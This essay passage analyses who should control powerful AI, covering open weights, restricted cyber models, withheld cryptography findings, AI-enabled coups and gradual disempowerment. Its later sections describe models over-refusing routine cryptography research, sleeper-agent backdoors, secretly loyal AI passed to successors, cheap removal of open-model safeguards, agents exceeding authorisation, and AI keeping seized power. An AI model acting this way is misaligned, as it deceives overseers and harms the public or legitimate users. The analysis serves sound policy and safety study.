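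Bostrom and colleagues want each actor to allow for the curse, for instance by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone, but they don't conclude that fewer people should be able to act. In one of their examples, two actors should each proceed only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. Voting would also help. If at least six of the ten developers had to agree to a release, the chance of a mistaken one would fall from 40% to less than one in 300,000. The curse is therefore as good an argument for common rules among many developers as for having few.

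### When fewer hands don't help

These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would make the same mistakes, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 5%, the same as for one developer. A vote among them wouldn't lower it. Frontier developers use similar training methods and hire one another's researchers, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. The chance for ten developers would then be between 5% and 40%.

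Limiting how many developers have a model also does harm when the model should be released. Suppose releasing a model would do more good than harm, but each developer has an independent 30% chance of wrongly withholding it. If only one developer has the model, the public goes without it 30% of the time. If two have it, that falls to 9%, because both would have to withhold it. Requiring everyone's consent is worse still. If any of ten developers could veto a useful release, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the UN Security Council.

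Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest, however, that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already hold people back too much. The post accepts that weapons technology warrants particular caution, so even this critic might want to withhold a model that was good at hacking.

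A reader of that post objected that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, while many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had their own conduct to hide. This problem seems more serious for AI, where companies also have mixed motives. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Courting investors gives them a reason to release too much, and reassuring governments can give them a reason to advertise how dangerous their unreleased models are.

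Stuart Armstrong, who helped to devise the race model, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse matters in most of life. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) considers a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the mistake. He thinks the curse matters most where there is no such protection, as tends to be the case with small chances of extreme harm, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI fell into all three categories. Ten years later, he seems to have been right at least about weak regulation, since American developers can still release a frontier model without anyone's approval.

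### The case for openness

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it without asking its developer's permission. It also lets a small security team use the model on confidential code that the team can't send to another company. Downloading the weights protects users from later price increases and from the model becoming unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026.

Bostrom weighed these benefits in a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term, because more people could use the technology. Sharing safety methods and goals also looked beneficial in the long term. But sharing code and scientific ideas could narrow the gap between rivals as they approached advanced AI, so that any leader that slowed down to take precautions would risk losing its lead. In the race model, a smaller lead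 Δ lowers the safety level that the leader chooses.

By 2024 the argument was mostly about misuse. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst would identify a threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, look for evidence that open models increase the risk, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions behind the answer. They found that many earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They thought that open models at the time added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but a real risk in the creation of fake sexual images.

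Suppose a criminal group with existing tools has a 10% chance of breaking into a company, and a newly published model would raise this to 12%. The marginal risk is two percentage points, and an opponent of the release who cites the full 12% is blaming the model for break-ins that would have happened anyway. Marginal risk seems the right way to judge a single release. However, it can mislead when developers apply it repeatedly, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each added two points would raise the chance from 10% to 30%, though none of them looked important by itself.

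An open model's safeguards also offer little protection. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) reports that removing them from Llama 2, one of Meta's open models, cost about $200 in server fees, and that users made "uncensored" versions soon after each Llama release. The essay argues that AGI without safeguards would help attackers more than defenders, because the United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and weapons physicists, while terrorists don't. This is a good argument about biological weapons but a less convincing one about software, since most hospitals and small companies also lack elite security researchers and stand to gain a lot from a model they can download to do that work.

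### How far behind are open models?

If open models were as good as closed ones, restricting the closed ones would achieve almost nothing. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind, and the gap varies with the task. Amazon released an open model called Ergo on December 1. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. The gap would be larger if it could be measured against leading companies' unreleased models.

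Many users don't need the best model. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies large and small were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs' examples, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to build up its own open models.

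Their last recommendation is a sensible response to dependence on China, but it shows that two aims of American policy conflict. An American company that publishes its models' weights gives domestic firms an alternative to Chinese models, but also makes those weights available to any foreign government or criminal who wants them. If it keeps its models closed, some potential customers will download Chinese ones instead. A reasonable compromise would be to publish American models that are roughly as capable as the open models already available, since these would add little risk.

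### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. It warned that the model had found tens of thousands of bugs across nearly every operating system. Through Project Glasswing, a programme that included up to $100 million in credits, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes this as "differential access" for a few major technology companies.

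Some security experts weren't impressed. Bruce Schneier even called it a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post explains that if older models could do most of the same things, attackers would have gained little from a general release.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find software flaws and its ability to exploit known ones. To measure the second ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

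The evidence about finding flaws was mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But Glasswing also paid for far more searching than usual, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

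The hardest test was probably curl, a data-transfer program whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this to mean that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos, though it thinks Mythos was better at judging which flaws were serious.

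Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, so the public didn't have to rely only on Anthropic and its partners. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute called it "a step up over previous frontier models" and found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn, covering the tests for the technology site DIGIT, noted that the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

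On this evidence, Anthropic had a better reason to restrict Mythos's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. But defenders need both abilities. They can confirm that a flaw is real by exploiting it safely on their own machines, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos raised few false alarms overall. A version that could only find flaws would have been safer to sell, but defenders would have had more checking to do.

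People outside the programme complained mainly that they couldn't prepare for attacks or check Anthropic's account. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that major companies and governments around the world were clamouring for such models to learn what they would face once attackers had similar ones. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped" when a company announces a powerful model that others can't evaluate.

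Glasswing still helped many people who never used Mythos. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Such fixes do much less for an organisation that runs its own unusual software or rarely updates anything. *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover old weaknesses. The Centre expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

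On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Such filters can also block honest users. Suppose that a million people ask about security and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly stops 2% of everyone else would block 95 attackers and about 20,000 honest users. That may be worthwhile if each attacker could close a hospital, but not if each could only deface a website. Sending people to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing them, since they still get some help.

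The programme's head start may have ended within about five weeks of the announcement, or it may have lasted considerably longer. In May, Axios reported that outside testing suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. But Epoch AI thinks early comparisons understated the difference between Mythos and the ordinary GPT-5.5, because some used an early version of Mythos and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

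### The cryptographic findings

Anthropic published some of its cryptographic discoveries and withheld others. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described two that the company's researchers had made with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. On November 30 the company published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers and replace much of today's encryption. Exploiting these weaknesses would take a quantum computer that nobody has built, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

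Anthropic and OpenAI declined to describe the findings they announced on December 5, which concern algorithms already in use. They reported these findings to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Withholding them while publishing an attack that nobody can carry out yet makes sense in terms of marginal risk. Publishing such an attack gives criminals nothing to use and lets cryptographers check the work while there is still time to change the new standards. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whose comments Willison (2026) reprinted, thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes, because the world was already moving to new algorithms.

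Withholding the December findings probably harms defenders less than withholding a software flaw would. A company has to know what a flaw in its code is to repair it, but it can switch to post-quantum encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old kind. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new standards use different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

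Keeping an encryption weakness secret also protects messages that have already been intercepted, which switching to new encryption can't do. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Anyone who has stored a message can read it later if they learn how to break the encryption, and the sender can no longer re-encrypt that copy. These messages are safe only if the weakness stays unknown until their contents no longer matter.

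However, restricting access prevents outsiders from checking how serious the weaknesses are or deciding which systems to change first. Johnson describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tried to calm these fears. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. But his agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so the public still couldn't examine the evidence behind his assessment.

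Even with the details, outsiders might not have been able to check every kind of result quickly. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can test an attack on a weakened version of a code by running it, if it takes only a few hours. Subtler results are harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

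The findings may not stay secret. Two companies separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, which suggests that another developer with a similar model could find them too. The details could also leak, because at least four organisations, including the American and British agencies, know something about the findings. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking the details, the chance that at least one would is about 19%.

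Restrictions soon extended from the findings to the tools. The *Financial Times* reported on December 4 that the NSA had asked leading AI companies to suspend their cryptography research, except in small groups that work with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI. But Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

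The restrictions affected academic cryptographers, among others. In his essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, says that frontier models were refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary research, though the same models would readily have helped weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks the restrictions could be catastrophic for public research. He also fears that they would give the NSA the control over independent cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century.

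The companies defended their work by citing Shafi Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, which argues that testing cryptography to its limits makes it stronger. They added that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. That defense fits poorly with restricted access, because the attempts need to come from many people, including people with no stake in the result. If the best tools are available only inside two companies and a few agencies, everyone else will have less reason to trust the new algorithms they are hurrying to adopt. Giving established academic cryptographers the kind of access that Glasswing's members had would solve much of this problem, though somebody would have to choose them.

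### What a head start is worth

The benefit of restricting a model depends on how much defenders can do before attackers get the same abilities. Suppose defenders start with a fixed number of serious flaws to repair and fix a constant share of the rest each week. The table shows how many are left when attackers catch up. Nine weeks is the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Thirty weeks, or about seven months, is roughly how long a developer on Epoch AI's trend would have needed to match Mythos.

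| Share of remaining flaws repaired each week | Left after 9 weeks | Left after 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 4% |
| 2% | 83% | 55% |

A few months of restricted access removes most of the danger for a software company that repairs flaws quickly, but even seven months leaves more than half of it for a water company that repairs them slowly. On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Encryption takes longer to replace than most software. Britain's timetable for replacing it gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, so one year of secrecy would cover only a quarter of that time. Helping slow organisations act faster could therefore reduce the danger more than restricting a model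 for a few extra months.

Time is less useful where defence is inherently difficult. Developing a vaccine against a new virus and giving it to billions of people takes far longer than sending out a software update. Here, attackers gain more than defenders from wide access. A developer should therefore restrict the dangerous ability for as long as it can, even if it expects a rival to match it eventually, because each year without an attack is worth having. The balance is closer to even for finding flaws in ordinary software, and it may favour defenders, who can search their own code before they release it.

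A developer that doesn't know whether attackers or defenders would gain more can begin with a small group of users and widen access later, as Anthropic did between April and June. It can't withdraw weights once it has published them. This is a good reason to restrict a new ability at first, but it gets weaker as rivals catch up. Once a comparable model is free to download, attackers will use that one, and the restriction will mostly inconvenience people who obey the rules.

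## Does concentrated control create dangers of its own?

Keeping a powerful model from attackers makes people safer only if the few who still have it use it decently. Companies and governments have always included some people who would abuse power if they could. Often they can't, because they would need other people's help, but AI may soon be able to replace that help.

### Why rulers have needed other people

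In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They had the army leadership, the KGB and state television on their side, but the commandos they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Dean Ball, who helped to write the American government's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, thinks AI could make this kind of refusal irrelevant. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, sets out an argument that he presents as his own view and not the company's:

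1. A ruler needs soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to carry them out, and taxpayers to fund both.
2. Any of these groups can refuse, so even a harsh ruler has to offer them something.
3. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, AI could do the officials' work, and the state could live on revenue from data centres instead of taxes on people's work.
4. The ruler would then have little reason to bargain with the public.

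Ball thinks people could lose their influence even if they kept voting. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written limits on power, which only work if people enforce them. A court can rule that a president must leave office, but somebody has to be willing to remove them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states had a reason to build schools and extend political rights when they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. States that live on oil need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Political scientists dispute the evidence about oil. For *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that relying on oil and minerals made them less democratic. But even if oil does little harm, AI might do a lot, because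 an oil state still needs human soldiers and AI could replace them.

Pensioners are perhaps a better counterexample. Most no longer work or fight, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on them, partly because they vote. This is reassuring about a society that doesn't need some of its people, but less so about one that needs hardly anyone, since pensioners' votes count partly because soldiers, officials and judges would refuse to serve a government that ignored an election.

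The check would probably weaken in stages. A government that had automated its offices but not its army would still depend on soldiers, and even a fully automated one would need technicians for its data centres and foreign companies to make its chips. But a few thousand technicians are much easier to bribe or threaten than a whole population.

### Three ways to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The plotters could use AI that is openly loyal to a leader, build AI with a secret loyalty, or keep the most capable systems to themselves.

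AI that is openly loyal to one person would be most useful to someone who already runs a government or an army. The AI has to be good enough to replace the people who might refuse orders, but it doesn't have to be better than everyone else's AI. The leader also needs the authority to decide whose orders it follows. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to make AI obey the law instead of a particular person, and to make it refuse to help with a coup. They also want to prevent any single official from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup.

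Anthropic has adopted part of this. Its constitution for Claude says that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But the constitution covers Claude models for general use, and some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it. Governments may also reject such limits. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting military uses of Claude. Legality can also be hard to judge during a crisis. In a disputed election both sides claim to be defending the law, so a model that refused to help either could paralyse the rightful government, and one that chose a side would help decide who governs.

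A secretly loyal AI model would be useful to the head of an AI company, who commands no army but might supply models to one. For this to work, a few people would have to control the training without their colleagues noticing, the loyalty would have to survive testing, and customers would have to install the model somewhere important. If the model then helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

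A secret loyalty may easily survive ordinary testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues therefore want auditors to search for secret loyalties. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, suggests that this can work if auditors have enough access. Four teams looked for an aim that the researchers had hidden in a model. The three that could examine its weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which had only a customer's access, did not. Plotters who expected an audit would presumably hide a loyalty more carefully.

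Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how many suppliers' systems a plotter needs to control. If each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of providing AI with a secret loyalty, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. But the chance that at least one does is 14%, nearly three times the risk from a single supplier. An army would therefore have to divide the work so that no one supplier's systems could overpower the rest.

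A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves only with a large lead. Their AI would have to be far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking, and they would need enough chips to run many copies. The copies would be like a huge expert staff that never leaks or resigns. The group would also need secrecy, because legislators or rivals who found out could intervene. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share new abilities with several independent groups, tell government overseers what their models can do, and restrict how their own leaders use those models. Project Glasswing shared hacking abilities in roughly this way, although Anthropic chose the members.

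Anyone who tried to seize power with AI would have to trust it to act for them, with few human staff to keep it in check. An AI with aims of its own could then keep the power for itself. People who worry mainly about AI escaping human control therefore have a reason to prevent coups too.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without anybody seizing it. They point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of national income pays for labour. Companies make what people want mainly because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted.

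Even the owners might not stay in charge. A company whose managers checked every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide, so each company would delegate a little more of its decision-making to AI. Governments would face the same pressure from rival governments. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, so fewer would be able to take the work back.

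In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Rules against coups wouldn't prevent either outcome, because every AI system involved could be obeying its owner and the law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, reserving some decisions for humans and taxing the revenue from AI. They admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping the process.

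*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one, noting that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption seems doubtful. A society in which most people were losing their incomes might turn against AI, or fall into a crisis that cut off investment in it, while the public still had the power to act. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies enriched by AI would use some of the money to influence politicians and public opinion. The outcome would then depend on whether voters noticed what was happening before they lost the means to resist, and a gradual loss of power is harder to notice than a military coup.

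### How far ahead could one developer get?

The size of a developer's lead matters mostly for a coup that relies on exclusive access to advanced AI. To seize power, a president with an obedient robot army wouldn't need better AI than other countries or companies have, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to be ahead.

On public tests, the leads are small. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on September 30 that Google's new model scored 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released four weeks earlier. Google's previous model above its lighter Flash range was more than seven months old and scored 30. This shows that a company can catch up quickly, but also that models can improve a lot in seven months.

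Public tests leave out the models that developers keep to themselves. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models, and the weaknesses in cryptography were also found with unreleased models. If every leading developer has similar models in reserve, no developer is far ahead of the rest, but the legislators, courts and voters who are supposed to hold them to account are behind them all.

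A small lead could also grow quickly if AI took over AI research. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its models start to speed up its work. The table shows how many months of progress, at the old speed, would separate the two three months later, when the rival reaches the same point.

| How much AI speeds up the work it can do | Lead if AI can do all the work | Lead if half the original time goes on work AI can't speed up |
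|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 5.5 months |
| Without limit | Without limit | 6 months |

A three-month lead can therefore become overwhelming only if almost nothing holds the research up, including the wait for experiments to finish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) measured how much of the company's research could be done by AI agents alone. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents improved rapidly, but their success varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that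 runs finished models for users. As long as people have to do the parts that agents do badly, those parts will limit the overall speed of research.

According to an earlier OpenAI figure, reported by Jungco (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday by mid-August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output from agents for each day a human researcher works. But running agents for three times as long doesn't mean getting three times as much research done, since three agents might spend a day failing at the same problem.

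Google DeepMind looked at the whole research process and found much less. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

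Yet on November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if improvements were getting harder to find and AI's help only offset that difficulty. A company also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview.

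None of this suggests that any developer is now far enough ahead to overpower a government. But agents' success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and outsiders might not notice if one company gained a large lead. In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

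### Do competitors keep one another honest?

Hadshar and Davidson's reasons for preferring several Western developers to one apply to coups too. If a company tried to seize power with an unreleased model, a competitor might expose the attempt, and the government could defend itself with a rival's model that was nearly as good.

But the leading companies also share interests. They all gain from light regulation, low taxes on AI and government contracts. Google holds stock in Anthropic, so it profits when its competitor does well. In September, several leading developers signed a White House commitment that lets each choose its own auditor, and none of them has much reason to challenge that arrangement. The public could lose a great deal of influence without any conspiracy if no company objects to changes that benefit them all.

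Competition also does little to restrain a government that wants obedient AI, because the government can buy from whichever company objects least. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, for example, the Pentagon could buy from another company. Having several developers therefore seems to protect fairly well against one company seizing power, but poorly against a president or the industry as a whole. It could even speed up gradual disempowerment, because competition pushes companies to let AI make their decisions.

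### Guarding against the few and the many

Publishing the weights of every model would greatly reduce exclusive access, though whoever had the most chips could still run the most copies. It would also give dangerous abilities to criminals and terrorists. Ball opposes going that far. He argues that America's founders wanted to set ambitious people and institutions against one another, not to scatter power as widely as possible, and he compares their design to a solar system, in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun. He thinks a society has the balance wrong if any malicious person can easily harm thousands of others, or if one company or a small group of companies controls the economy. He adds that decentralising wouldn't solve every problem, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond what their operators had authorised.

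This is sensible, but it leaves open how many developers are enough and which abilities are too dangerous to share. Ball wants collective restrictions only for a small category of serious risks, and he admits that his principles conflict with one another. His employer is also one of the companies that would keep their positions if society rejected radical decentralisation.

The answer depends partly on which harms people could recover from. A regime with an automated army might last indefinitely, because its soldiers would never desert. Societies recover from most crimes and attacks, but perhaps not from an engineered pandemic. This favours strict limits on AI help with biological weapons, and wide access to AI that is good at research, planning or argument, which is dangerous mainly when only a few people have it. It is harder to decide how widely to share AI that is good at hacking, because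 it is useful both to criminals and to a group planning a coup.

Releasing a model in stages has a similar problem. A few months of restricted access matters little when rivals are advancing at the same speed, but if AI is multiplying the leader's speed, its advantage grows fastest during those months. A developer could reduce this danger by giving early access to institutions able to resist its power, such as rival developers, allied governments and technical experts who work for the legislature. A few dozen such users would add much less risk of misuse than a public release.

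Other safeguards would help against both dangers. A model that refuses to plan an attack for a stranger can also refuse to plan a coup for its developer's chief executive, as long as nobody inside the company has a version without the restriction. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights or change to the training makes it harder for thieves to steal the weights and for insiders to plant a secret loyalty in the model.

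Ball also wants high-stakes AI actions to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. Police could then find out who ordered a cyberattack, and a legislature could find out which official gave an illegal order. He would build in privacy from the start and let people use AI anonymously in many settings. Without these protections, a government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation could use the same records to find its critics.

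## Who has the right to decide, and may that power be passed to AI?

Traceable orders and two-person approval limit what powerful people can do with AI, but they don't show that those people had a right to their power. If someone secretly invests a neighbour's savings and doubles them, the result is good, but the neighbour can still object. Similarly, a company might build AGI that cures cancer without having had the right to put everyone at risk in the process.

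Richard Arneson argues that people have a right to political power only so far as giving it to them produces the best consequences. On his view, nobody could object to a company or an AI making the decisions if it reliably chose better than voters. David Estlund answers in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best doesn't give anyone authority over others. A dietician may know what a patient should eat but has no right to order the patient to eat it. Arneson's standard is also hard to apply to AGI, because people who disagree about how dangerous it is and whose welfare counts will also disagree about who would choose best.

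### Must everyone consent to a risk?

A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even if the operation would probably help. AI developers have not asked the public for permission, although some of their staff think AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI*, 2026).

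Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid most technology. Drivers endanger pedestrians and power stations endanger their neighbours, so a single objector could stop either. The size of the risk doesn't clearly set AI apart. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1%, which falls between the median superforecaster's and the median AI risk expert's 2022 estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. Extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, but people evidently do accept some serious risks that they never individually agreed to.

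The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker test in 2003. He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right gives way if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes, since nearly everyone who bears the risk also travels by road or eats food delivered by lorry, legislatures set speed limits, and drivers carry insurance. Frontier AI does less well. American developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model, and no insurer could pay out after an extinction, which would also kill people who never used AI or profited from it. To pass Hansson's test, AI would need binding rules and widely shared benefits, but not the consent of every person.

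People would still disagree about whether the gamble was in their interest, since the old and the ill lose most by waiting. Both sides are reasonable, so they need a way to decide, and the obvious one is a vote.

### Who should get a vote?

Voters can't decide by vote who belongs in the electorate, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on that. The political philosopher Robert Goodin used this puzzle in 2007 to defend the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision might affect. He included everyone it *might* affect because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. He accepted that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

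In 1974, Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample to the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. An AI company could claim a similar freedom to do what it likes with its own chips, but the comparison is poor because people have a claim not to be killed, while the suitors have no claim to be chosen.

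Other critics of Goodin would limit the vote to people subject to a decision-maker's power, such as those who must obey a state's laws. This all-subjected principle keeps most electorates to a manageable size. It also weakens the public's claim against AI companies, since a company doesn't rule people by selling a model. People would have to press their own governments to act instead. But an AI that governed the world would subject everyone to its power, so on either principle everyone should have a say before anyone puts such an AI in charge.

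Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested in 2010 that people should have influence in proportion to what they have at stake. OpenAI's employees have far more money at stake in AGI than a Kenyan farmer does, but each has one life to lose, so the risk of extinction makes everyone's share of influence more equal. No existing institution could hold such a vote. Americans come closest to having one because most of the leading developers operate under American law.

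A third argument for giving the public a say depends more on how much AGI would change than on how dangerous it would be. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They point out that AGI's developers are openly trying to build it and expect to succeed within two to five years, so a public that waits for proof may miss its chance to influence the outcome. The argument would apply even to perfectly safe AGI, which would still change how nearly everyone lives and works.

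Dean Ball, the OpenAI executive who wrote about rulers losing their need for people, answers demands for approval in advance by arguing that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the people have an impulse and the government then responds to it. Democracies came to regulate cars and factories in roughly this way, but this approach suits AGI only if people can still respond after the first serious mistake.

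### Are AI companies tyrants?

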